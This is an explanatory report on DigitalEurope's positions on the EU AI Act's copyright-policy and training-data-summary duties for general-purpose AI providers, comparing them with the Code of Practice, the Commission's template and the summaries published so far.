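# DigitalEurope on AI training-data summaries and copyright opt-outs under the EU AI Act

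## The two legal duties and DigitalEurope's part in the debate

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, images, sound and video, much of it copied from the open web and much of it under copyright. The Act therefore gives every provider, the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, two duties towards authors, publishers, producers and other rightsholders. Each provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

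DigitalEurope, a Brussels trade association for the technology industry, accepts both duties and has lobbied over how far they should extend. Its argument depends on an older law that the first duty refers to.

### Text and data mining and the opt-out

Copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission, and a program has to copy web pages before it can analyse them. Directive (EU) 2019/790, the Copyright Directive, therefore makes two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers mining for scientific research. Article 4 covers mining for any other purpose, including commercial ones, and AI developers rely on it. DigitalEurope holds that Article 4 extends to training generative models, but this is disputed.

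Article 4 has two conditions that matter here. The first is that the miner must have lawful access to the work. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), since superseded, applied this condition to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. Crawlers were to copy only "lawfully accessible" works and not to circumvent the technological measures that protect content. The second condition is the opt-out in Article 4(3). According to a paper by the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, the exception applies unless the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". For works on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable. The best-known way to make one is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which parts of the site not to visit.

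Suppose a newspaper lets anyone read its articles online. Under the exception, a developer may copy them for mining without asking or paying, unless the newspaper has made a valid reservation, in which case the developer needs a licence. A crawler that breaks through a paywall has no lawful access, so it cannot use the exception even if the newspaper has reserved nothing. The default thus favours the miner, and much of the later quarrel is about how hard it is in practice for rightsholders to change it.

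### What Article 53 of the AI Act adds

The AI Act leaves the exception and the opt-out unchanged but adds obligations overseen by a public regulator, the AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 53(1)(c), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to adopt a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights. The policy must in particular identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". A provider therefore has to look for opt-outs and cannot excuse missing one because its crawler was too crude to recognise it.

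Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their models' training content, using a template from the AI Office. The article does not define sufficient detail, but recital 107 gives some guidance. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act that help in interpreting its articles but impose no duties. According to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 107*, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It is meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise and enforce their rights. A provider might list the main data collections it used, such as large databases or archives, and describe its other sources in narrative form. The summary should also take due account of trade secrets and confidential business information.

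Rightsholders can cite the word "comprehensive" in that compromise and the stated purpose of enforcement, since an author needs to know whether a particular work was in the data to enforce their rights, while providers can cite "instead of technically detailed" and the protection of trade secrets. The recital does not rank these aims, so whoever wrote the template had to decide how much providers should disclose.

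Providers of open-source models must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 53(2) exempts many of them from the technical documentation duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b), but the exemption does not cover the copyright and summary duties in points (c) and (d).

### When the duties apply

Both duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. The current text of Article 113 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the chapter on general-purpose models from that date, except for Article 101, which covers fines for their providers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the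 summary, a provider that fails to publish one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

Article 111(3) gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time allows for the possibility that a developer may not have kept good records of data it gathered years earlier. For the summary, the European Commission also lets providers of these older models leave out information that is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they state and justify the gap.

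A substantial revision of the Act left these dates unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Article 53(1)(c) or (d) or the deadline for older general-purpose models. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), which the think tank Future of Privacy Forum updated after the revision, still gives that deadline as 2 August 2027.

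### The duties, the template and the Code

Two further documents set out how providers can meet the duties. Providers must use the Commission's template for the summary, which was published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duties took effect. They may add information to it but may not use their own form instead. The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 has a chapter on the copyright policy, and signing it is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process open to companies, rightsholders and others.

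A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can expect less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that demonstrate compliance another way. A provider that does not sign has the same duty and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting it. Elon Musk's xAI must do this for copyright because it signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security.

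Signing a code of practice may protect a company less than it appears to. EU product law often gives companies that follow an official European standard, called a harmonised standard, a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat them as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. Article 53(4) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards and not to codes. Recital 41 of the 2026 amending regulation describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no such presumption. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts a law into effect. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. A signatory can rely on that assessment, but its compliance is still judged against the duty in Article 53(1)(c).

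For a lobby group, the template had the most direct consequences because every provider has to fill it in. There was more room to negotiate over the Code, but the result was less certain.

### Whom DigitalEurope represents

DigitalEurope began in 1999, when two associations for the information and telecommunications industries merged, and took its present name in 2009. Its members are companies and national trade associations. Its copyright paper of November 2024 listed 108 corporations and 41 national associations. According to its website, it now has 137 corporations and 45 national associations as members and represents more than 56,000 businesses, most of them through the national associations.

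DigitalEurope's corporate members in September 2024 included several large developers of AI models, among them Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies have not all taken the same position on the AI Act. Amazon and Microsoft are on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code of Practice, but Meta is not. The membership also included companies with large copyright holdings, such as the publishers RELX and Pearson, the broadcaster Sky, and Sony. Most other members, such as Siemens, Bosch, Airbus, Philips and Visa, make or use technology but are not known for general-purpose models.

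Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying in Brussels, has described DigitalEurope as a voice of "Big Tech". DigitalEurope (2026) rejected that description in a reply of 23 February 2026, saying that large technology companies are a small part of its broad membership. It added that each member has one vote and every corporate member pays the same fee, so no company can gain extra influence by paying more.

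The voting rule is a fair answer to the charge that a few companies formally control the association, but it is a weaker answer on specialised subjects. A model developer has more reason than a machinery maker to spend staff time on training data, even though their votes are equal, and the reply does not show who worked on which paper. The copyright papers are most safely read as the agreed position of a mixed industry body that includes some of the companies most affected by the two duties. National members such as Bitkom in Germany and Numeum in France also lobby under their own names, and their views are not DigitalEurope's.

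### What DigitalEurope has published

Its record on the subject is short:

- 4 February 2016: a position on text and data mining, from the period before the Copyright Directive.
- November 2018: an open letter calling for a "broad and mandatory" TDM exception, which DigitalEurope hosts on its website and cites in its later work.
- 18 November 2024: *Copyright and AI*, its main statement on both AI Act duties.
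- 4 June 2025: *Digital simplification package*, a set of proposals for amending the AI Act, with one footnote on copyright.

A paper on the wider digital omnibus followed on 16 February 2026.

DigitalEurope has changed its position on text and data mining. DigitalEurope (2016) argued that the right to read includes the right to mine. Once a person has lawful access to a work, it said, mining it is "completely outside the realm of copyright" and needs no permission. On that view, rightsholders would have no right to reserve, so an opt-out would make no sense. The 2019 directive instead treated mining as a use that needs an exception, and it let rightsholders withdraw their works from the general one. By 2024 DigitalEurope was defending this arrangement as a "delicate balance" that legislators should leave alone.

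DigitalEurope's *Copyright and AI* (2024) came out about eight months before the Code and the template, while both could still be influenced. The six-page paper covers the Copyright Directive, the AI Act and works made with AI, and its executive summary makes four recommendations to the Commission. The Commission should concentrate on implementing the directive and the AI Act, because reopening the directive would mean years of negotiation and less legal certainty for everyone. It should support simple, internationally recognised standards for machine-readable opt-outs, based on standards already widely used. The training-data summary should be detailed enough to help rightsholders, but it should also be technically feasible, avoid excessive burdens, and protect trade secrets, confidential business information and model safety. Purely AI-generated content should receive no copyright protection,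 while AI-assisted work with enough human creativity may qualify under existing law.

DigitalEurope's *Digital simplification package* (2025) asked for general-purpose models already on the market to be exempt from the new rules unless their developers changed them enough to produce a distinct model. Without this exemption, DigitalEurope warned, companies might withdraw older models when the cost of compliance exceeded the benefit of keeping them. In a footnote, it excluded the copyright policy and the training-data summary from the request, writing that they "should continue to apply from August 2027". The 2026 revision did not grant the exemption, so providers of older models also face that deadline for their other duties under Article 53.

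## Respecting opt-outs and the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice

### What DigitalEurope wanted from the Code

DigitalEurope published its copyright paper in November 2024, when the experts drafting the Code had barely started. It hoped they would clarify what a copyright policy should contain, but wrote that guidance "must not go beyond what is required by the AI Act", EU copyright legislation and the existing case law of the Court of Justice of the EU.

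There was no such case law on generative AI. *Like Company*, the first copyright case on the subject to reach the Court, was still undecided when Advocate General Szpunar gave his advisory opinion on 3 November 2026, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026). Keeping to existing case law therefore left disputed questions open, including what counts as a valid opt-out.

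DigitalEurope's starting point for opt-outs was robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner sets rules for each crawler by name. DigitalEurope called the file widely used but admitted that it "has room for improvement". Some rightsholders feared that crawlers might ignore it, and some stakeholders wanted finer control, because robots.txt governs only a crawler's visits and not how its owner later uses the pages. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data can do so through robots.txt only if the crawler's owner uses differently named crawlers for search and training.

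DigitalEurope therefore asked the Commission to support improvements to robots.txt and other recognised standards. It described two newer tools as "helpful contributions". The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a website declare in a standard form that it reserves its text and data mining rights, and "Do Not Train" is a tool from the company Spawning. DigitalEurope also suggested a voluntary code of conduct for web crawlers.

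The association promised to contribute to drafting the Code. It does not appear to have published comments of its own on the drafts, the final text or the later consultation on opt-outs, so the November 2024 paper is the best public record of what it wanted from the copyright chapter.

### What signatories commit to

The final version of the copyright chapter contains five measures. Under Measure 1.1, signatories set out their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make someone in the company responsible for it. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary of the policy. This gives DigitalEurope the clarification it hoped for and places little burden on providers.

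Measure 1.2, on lawful access, bars signatories from bypassing paywalls or other technological protections. Their crawlers must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

Measure 1.3, on opt-outs, is the closest to DigitalEurope's requests. Signatories' crawlers must follow robots.txt as specified by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. They must also follow later versions if the IETF shows that AI providers and content providers can implement them. Signatories must follow another machine-readable opt-out protocol if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in talks at EU level. AI providers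 take part in those talks, so a protocol that they firmly reject is unlikely to meet that last condition.

The same measure requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and to let rightsholders receive automatic notice of changes. It encourages companies that run search engines to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's place in the search index. Together with Measure 1.2, these rules serve much of the purpose of DigitalEurope's proposed crawler code.

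The last two measures cover matters that DigitalEurope's paper did not discuss. Measure 1.4 requires providers to adopt technical safeguards to stop models from reproducing training content in an infringing way, and to ban infringing uses in their terms. Developers of open-source models may instead warn users against such uses in the documentation. Measure 1.5 requires a contact point and a complaints procedure for rightsholders.

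Whether the chapter stays within DigitalEurope's limit depends on how one reads Article 53(1)(c). The article does not mention piracy lists or complaints procedures, so a strict reader could call them additions. But it requires a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole, and both are plausible parts of such a policy. Only companies that sign the Code commit to them. Signing does not protect a company from copyright claims, because the chapter's recitals state that adhering to the Code does not constitute compliance with copyright law.

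CCIA Europe, another technology industry association, criticised the Code on the day it came out. In its statement *AI Act* (2025), its policy manager Boniface de Champris said that the text "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, CCIA Europe thought that the provisions on complaints and opt-outs had become worse. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions".

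### From the third draft to the final text

Comparing the final text with the draft of 11 March 2025 partly supports both complaints. That draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, relied heavily on promises to make an effort. The final text made most of these promises firmer and dropped one.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
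|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude recognised piracy domains with no substantial legitimate uses | Commitment to exclude recognised persistent infringers |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to identify and comply with them | Commitment to identify and comply with them, but protocols without a standards body's approval must also be technically implementable |
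| Datasets collected by others | "Reasonable efforts" to find out whether the collector's crawlers followed robots.txt | No commitment, though copyright law still applies |
| Infringing output | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing reproduction |
| Complaints | A way to lodge complaints, with a right to refuse unfounded or excessive ones | Duty to act diligently and within a reasonable time, with exceptions for unfounded or identical complaints |

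On 28 March 2025, between the two versions, a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders rejected the draft. The *Joint statement on the third draft*, published on the website of STM, an association of academic publishers, concluded that "no Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". Some of the coalition's objections were stronger than others.

DigitalEurope's complaint about "reasonable efforts" was accurate, and the final Code omits the phrase. Signatories still have some room for judgement, since safeguards on output need only be proportionate and the recitals tie such measures to a provider's size.

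The coalition had argued that the draft weakened providers' duty to check datasets collected by others, but the drafters then removed the measure entirely. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at the firm William Fry found the final copyright section stricter but lacking safeguards against misuse of third-party data. The loss is real but limited, because the deleted measure only required providers to look for or request information about the collector's crawlers and expressly ruled out any duty to check individual works.

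The coalition also wrote that robots.txt was the only opt-out method that providers had to recognise. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, similarly objected that the draft pushed aside alternatives such as metadata tags and website terms. This overstated the draft, which also required signatories to make best efforts to comply with other protocols that met its conditions. The objection still has practical force because robots.txt remains the only protocol named in the Code, and talks at EU level have not yet produced agreement on another.

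The coalition had a weaker case when it wrote that providers did not have to disclose whether or how they complied with opt-outs. The draft already required "reasonable measures" to give rightsholders information on this, and the final text requires providers to publish it. But providers have to describe only their methods, so a rightsholder still cannot learn from these descriptions whether a particular work was copied.

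Two further objections led to partial improvements. The coalition called the list of piracy sites narrow and incomplete. The wording is now firmer, but it still does not cover pirate sites on which no court or authority has ruled. The coalition also called the complaints procedure an "empty gesture". Signatories must now act on complaints, but only on those about breaches of the Code. In a further statement on 30 July 2025, rightsholder groups said they were still dissatisfied with the final package.

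Industry associations also wanted changes to the third draft, but their joint statement of April 2025, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, did not mention copyright. It called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and asked for lighter reporting and clearer rules for companies that modify models. DigitalEurope was not among the 15 signatories, which included NLdigital, Technology Ireland and at least two DigitalEurope members, Bitkom and Numeum. The list in Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* has Danish Entrepreneurs instead of Numeum.

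### A copy on someone else's website

Suppose a photographer blocks AI crawlers in her website's robots.txt file. A travel blog has copied one of her pictures without asking, and the blog's robots.txt file allows all crawlers. If a signatory's crawler copies the picture from the blog, the signatory has still followed the Code's rule on robots.txt, because each file covers only its own site. A TDMRep declaration on the photographer's server wouldn't cover the blog's copy either.

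Measure 1.2 does not help her either, because the blog has no paywall and no court has found it to be a persistent infringer. If the signatory instead obtained the picture in a dataset that another organisation had collected, the deleted measure on such datasets would have made little difference, because the collector's crawler would also have respected the blog's robots.txt file.

An opt-out stored inside the image file can travel with the picture. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, worked with the PLUS Coalition to create a marker for this, the Data Mining property, in its photo metadata standard. If the blog kept the metadata, a crawler could read the photographer's reservation. But websites routinely strip metadata from images, and it is unclear whether signatories must look for this marker before the EU-level talks approve it. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asked the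 AI Office in June 2026 to recognise the marker.

Fingerprinting could catch the copy even if its file name has changed and its metadata has been altered or removed, because software computes a compact signature from the picture's content and compares it with the signatures of other images. The European Commission reported in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was finalising a study of an opt-out registry based on fingerprinting. The photographer would have to register her pictures, and developers would have to check their data against the registry. No such registry is in operation under the Code.

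She could complain under Measure 1.5 if she discovered the copying. However, the procedure covers breaches of the Code's commitments, and here the signatory can answer that it kept them. Measure 1.4 protects her only if the trained model later reproduces her picture in an infringing way.

Copyright law may still protect her where the Code does not. Article 4(3) lets rightsholders reserve the use of their works, and the blog's owner is not the rightsholder. On that reading, her reservation could apply to the picture wherever it appears. Measure 1.3 also expressly leaves her rights under the directive intact. But a developer can argue that a reservation is not "appropriate" if a crawler cannot find it. The European Commission leaves the meaning and scope of such reservations to the Court of Justice.

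### The missing list of opt-out protocols

The Commission has tried to settle which protocols signatories must follow besides robots.txt. It opened a consultation under Measure 1.3 and extended the deadline from 9 to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. AEPO-ARTIS, an organisation for performers' rights, told its members that the consultation covered seven technical solutions from a study by the EU Intellectual Property Office. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission planned to publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review it at least every two years.

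CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* found strong disagreement in the responses, and the Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026 to discuss them. According to de Champris (2026) in *Copyright & AI*, the disagreement continued there and the Commission delayed a planned second workshop. He also wrote that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, which would have kept DigitalEurope from attending.

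TDMRep and file metadata have attracted the most criticism from industry. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) opposed TDMRep, putting its adoption below 3%. De Champris objected that French publishers had developed it through a community group and that no formal standards body had approved it. He also argued that metadata is easy to alter, often disappears and cannot reliably show who owns a work. DigitalEurope was friendlier to TDMRep in 2024, but a protocol with so few users would fail DigitalEurope's own test of building on widely used standards.

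The case against metadata is less convincing. Many files lose their metadata, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but not a reason for a crawler to ignore an opt-out that is still in the file. The risk of false ownership claims is a stronger objection, although robots.txt has a similar problem, since a site's owner often does not own the copyright in everything on the site.

The list was still missing in the autumn. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, reported in *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October, that there was no agreed standard and that robots.txt was not being respected. It proposed a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

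Signatories have meanwhile compared how they carry out the chapter in a taskforce that the Commission convenes. At its second meeting, in March 2026, they discussed how to reduce the risk of infringing output through data selection, training and deployment, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*. This discussion concerned Measure 1.4 and did not settle which opt-outs count. The fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered transparency about crawling and opt-outs, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports.

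AI companies may now make the improvement to robots.txt that DigitalEurope wanted. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a new signal against AI training by 2027. According to Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, a website could use the signal to refuse training by all crawlers with a few lines in its existing robots.txt file, instead of adding each new crawler to a list. An Anthropic employee wrote the proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it, but Cooper expects that support from such large companies could make it a standard in practice. She also notes that it has no equivalent setting for search. Because each website sets the signal in its own robots.txt file, the photographer's setting would still not cover the copy on the travel blog.

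## The public summary of training data

### What DigitalEurope wanted in the summary

In its November 2024 paper, DigitalEurope accepted the purpose of the training-data summary. It wrote that the summary should help copyright holders "identify whether their content has been used" in training, so that they can enforce their rights.

DigitalEurope proposed a summary close to the one described in recital 107. Providers would name their main data collections, including large public and private datasets, and describe their other sources in prose. They would not have to reveal how they filter, process and enrich data, the data's statistical properties, or training parameters such as weights, the numbers a model learns during training. DigitalEurope called this strategic information that competitors could exploit. It also thought providers could reasonably leave out licensing agreements that they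 must keep confidential.

These contents would often not achieve the purpose. A novelist who reads that a developer used a certain private database of books cannot tell whether her novel is in it unless she can search the database, and DigitalEurope did not suggest another way for her to find out.

### From the consultation to the template

The AI Office consulted the public between 30 July and 18 September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. On 17 January 2025 it presented the results, along with an outline of the template, to the working group on copyright for the Code of Practice. According to the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), industry respondents opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the exact composition of the data, or how providers process it. Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted providers to list all their sources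 work by work. The AI Office proposed that providers disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

The European Commission published the final version of its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* in July 2025, after 111 stakeholders had commented. The template covers data from every stage of training, whether or not the data is protected by copyright, but not material that a finished model only looks up while answering a question.

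A provider first gives general information about itself, the model and the training data. For each modality (a type of content, such as text or images), it ticks one of three size ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), a 10,000-fold difference. Under the January outline, providers would have given actual amounts, separately for most sources.

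The central part of the template deals with the sources of the data:

- For free public datasets, the provider gives the name of each large one and a link to it. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for any one modality. The January threshold was 5%, so this rule became stricter.
- For data licensed commercially from rightsholders or their representatives, the provider states only that it has such licences and which modalities they cover. The January outline also asked for the amount of data.
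- For other private datasets, the provider names the main ones only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms. In January the AI Office had wanted a list of all those above 5%.
- For websites that the provider crawled itself or through a contractor, it gives the crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the period of collection, a description of the content and a list of domain names.
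- For user data, it states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
- For synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models, it names the models if they are on the market and otherwise describes them.

The list must contain the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, need only list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. If a larger company and a small firm each used content from 2 million domains, the larger company would list 200,000 and the small firm 1,000. The January outline did not extend this lower requirement to small firms whose models posed systemic risks, but the final template does.

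The ranking is hard to apply. In January the AI Office wanted a separate top 10% for each modality. The final text instead uses one ranking by size "in a representative manner across all modalities", without explaining how to compare an hour of video with a page of text. Within weeks, Bertuzzi (2025) reported uncertainty on this point in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. If a provider counted bytes, video sites could displace newspapers from the list.

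In the last part of the template, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable.

### DigitalEurope's requests and the final template

| DigitalEurope's request | Final template | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Help rightsholders find out whether their content was used | List of the largest crawled domains, but no individual works | Partly granted |
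| Name the main public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset | Granted |
| Name the main private datasets | Names only where publicly known | Partly granted |
| Describe other sources in prose | Prose, plus a domain list for crawled websites | Partly granted |
| Protect filtering, processing and enrichment | General account of opt-out measures and removal of illegal content | Mostly granted |
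| Protect statistical properties and training parameters | Broad size ranges and languages, but no parameters | Mostly granted |
| Leave out confidential licensing agreements | Existence of licences and modalities covered | Mostly granted |
| Avoid an excessive burden | No list of works, and a shorter domain list for small firms | Partly granted |

The Commission refused none of these requests outright. It required less disclosure about private datasets than DigitalEurope had accepted. The association's paper included large private datasets among those to be named, with an exception only for confidential licences. The domain list is the main requirement that goes beyond the paper. DigitalEurope also wanted the template to protect model safety, which the explanatory notice does not mention separately.

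DigitalEurope does not appear to have published a reaction to the final template, so it is unclear whether it considers the domain list an excessive burden.

### Models already on the market

DigitalEurope's June 2025 paper proposed an exemption for existing models, but a footnote excluded the two copyright duties from it. The footnote matters most for the summary, because without it a developer that left an old model unchanged would never have had to publish one under the proposal. Open Future, a think tank that promotes openness online, gives GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as examples of systems that benefit from the later deadline in its critique *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. Rightsholders are particularly interested in models of that generation because the developers collected the data before any duty to disclose it applied.

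The footnote also keeps summaries useful for newer models. When a developer builds a new version from an existing model, the template lets it describe only the added data and refer to the original model's summary for the rest. If the original were exempt, most of the data could remain undisclosed. A temporary gap of this kind already exists. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found that the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B gave no details of the earlier model behind it, which they assumed predated the duty.

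DigitalEurope's concession was still modest, because it left an existing deadline in place and providers of older models may omit information they cannot recover with reasonable effort. Open Future also warned that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to gain more time, and the footnote does not prevent this.

### What one publisher could learn

Suppose a large company trains a model on its own crawl of 2 million websites, a licensed news archive and its users' chatbot conversations. The publisher of a regional newspaper wants to know whether the company used the paper's articles. The articles are on the newspaper's website, older ones are in the archive, and some users have pasted articles into the chatbot.

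The newspaper's website ranks 300,000th by the amount of content taken, so it is not among the 200,000 domains the company must list. From the kind of summary DigitalEurope described, the publisher might learn only that the company crawled news sites in several languages. The template gives the publisher the crawler's name and the months it was active, so the publisher can check its server logs to see whether the crawler visited. The publisher still cannot tell whether its articles survived filtering and were used in training. The work-by-work list that rightsholders wanted would identify each article.

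The company licensed the archive from an aggregator that had the right to act for the newspaper. Under DigitalEurope's proposal, the company could leave a confidential agreement out of the summary. Under the template, it discloses that it has licensed text but not from whom. To learn of the licence, the publisher would have to ask the aggregator. A full list would make that unnecessary, but the publisher needs one least in this case because its own representative agreed to the use. The Commission gave a similar reason for requiring so little detail about licensed data.

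Both DigitalEurope's prose description and the template would show that the company trained on chatbot conversations, but not that users had pasted the newspaper's articles into them. To produce a full list, the company would have to search private conversations for protected text, which would be costly and intrusive.

If the newspaper's site had ranked 150,000th, the company would have had to list it, but not to say which articles it used. A small firm making the same crawl would have had to list only 1,000 sites. For unlisted sites, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used protected content from a particular domain. Providers may refuse, but the publisher can still seek information through the courts.

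### How much detail is enough

On 30 July 2025, six days after the template appeared, a broad coalition of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it along with the Code and the Commission's guidelines. News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) called the package "a missed opportunity". The coalition said the template would not provide sufficient transparency about most of the protected works used in training, and complained that the Commission had largely ignored its feedback. It asked the Commission to revisit the package.

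The coalition is right that the template serves its stated purpose poorly for most websites. Providers can leave nine in ten crawled domains off the list, and the owners of those domains are likely to include many small publishers, who are least able to investigate by other means. The changes after January mostly favoured providers, although the lower threshold for public datasets did not.

The legal case for a complete list of works is weaker. Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary, and recital 107 says it should not be technically detailed. The Commission relied on both points when it declined to require details of individual works. The European Parliament has since called for itemised lists, but a list of millions of articles would be hard to call a summary under the present wording.

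The trade-secret argument is strongest for a developer's filtering methods and the proportions in which it mixes its sources. These choices affect how well a model performs, and a competitor could easily copy them. A complete list of the pages used could reveal some of this, because a competitor could compare it with a public crawl and work out what the filter had removed.

The argument is much weaker when a single publisher asks a single question. If a company confirms that it used content from one newspaper's website, a competitor learns almost nothing about its methods. A duty to answer such questions would help the publisher in the example and leave most of the secrets intact. But providers would need to check who was asking and keep searchable records, and a large group of rightsholders could combine the answers to learn more. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, has pointed out that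 even the present summary takes money and staff, and warned against using the template to demand overly detailed information. Still, the Commission already recommends answering these requests in good faith, so it evidently considers this feasible for at least some providers.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* instead criticised the template for accepting broad ranges rather than precise figures on the size and composition of datasets. Precise figures would help researchers compare models, but a publisher could not learn from them whether a developer had used its work. They would also come closer to revealing how companies train their models, which is the information companies have the best reason to protect.

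### What providers have published

Few providers published summaries at first. Blankvoort and his colleagues searched for them in January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect, and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as the required summary.

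They assessed each document against up to 242 criteria, giving more weight to those they thought important. The transparency score measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measured whether readers could find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
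| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by saying it follows the law on personal information. It left out the section on user data.

The scores are a rough guide to quality and cannot show whether a provider broke the law. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory and left out questions that did not apply. One of them scored each document, and another checked the result. Bria trained only on licensed data, which the template covers in very little detail, so it could score highly without naming any source.

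Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group that includes two of the study's authors, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Their average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

Some of the faults it found do not depend on a scoring method. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Some, including Mistral, had not identified their crawlers, so the regional publisher could not check its server logs for them. Most said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The template doesn't require a domain list for such ready-made archives, so a publisher needs the version to know where to look.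 The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act.

AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and the lab has graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness. The list also names 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab found none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Pleias, a small developer, has the best result, with A+ on both measures for one of its summaries. Among the large companies that were DigitalEurope members in 2024, Nvidia received B for transparency and C+ for usefulness for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. Amazon received C+ on both measures for Nova 2 Lite, and Meta received C and D+ for Muse Spark. OpenAI received C+ and D+ for GPT-6 Astra.

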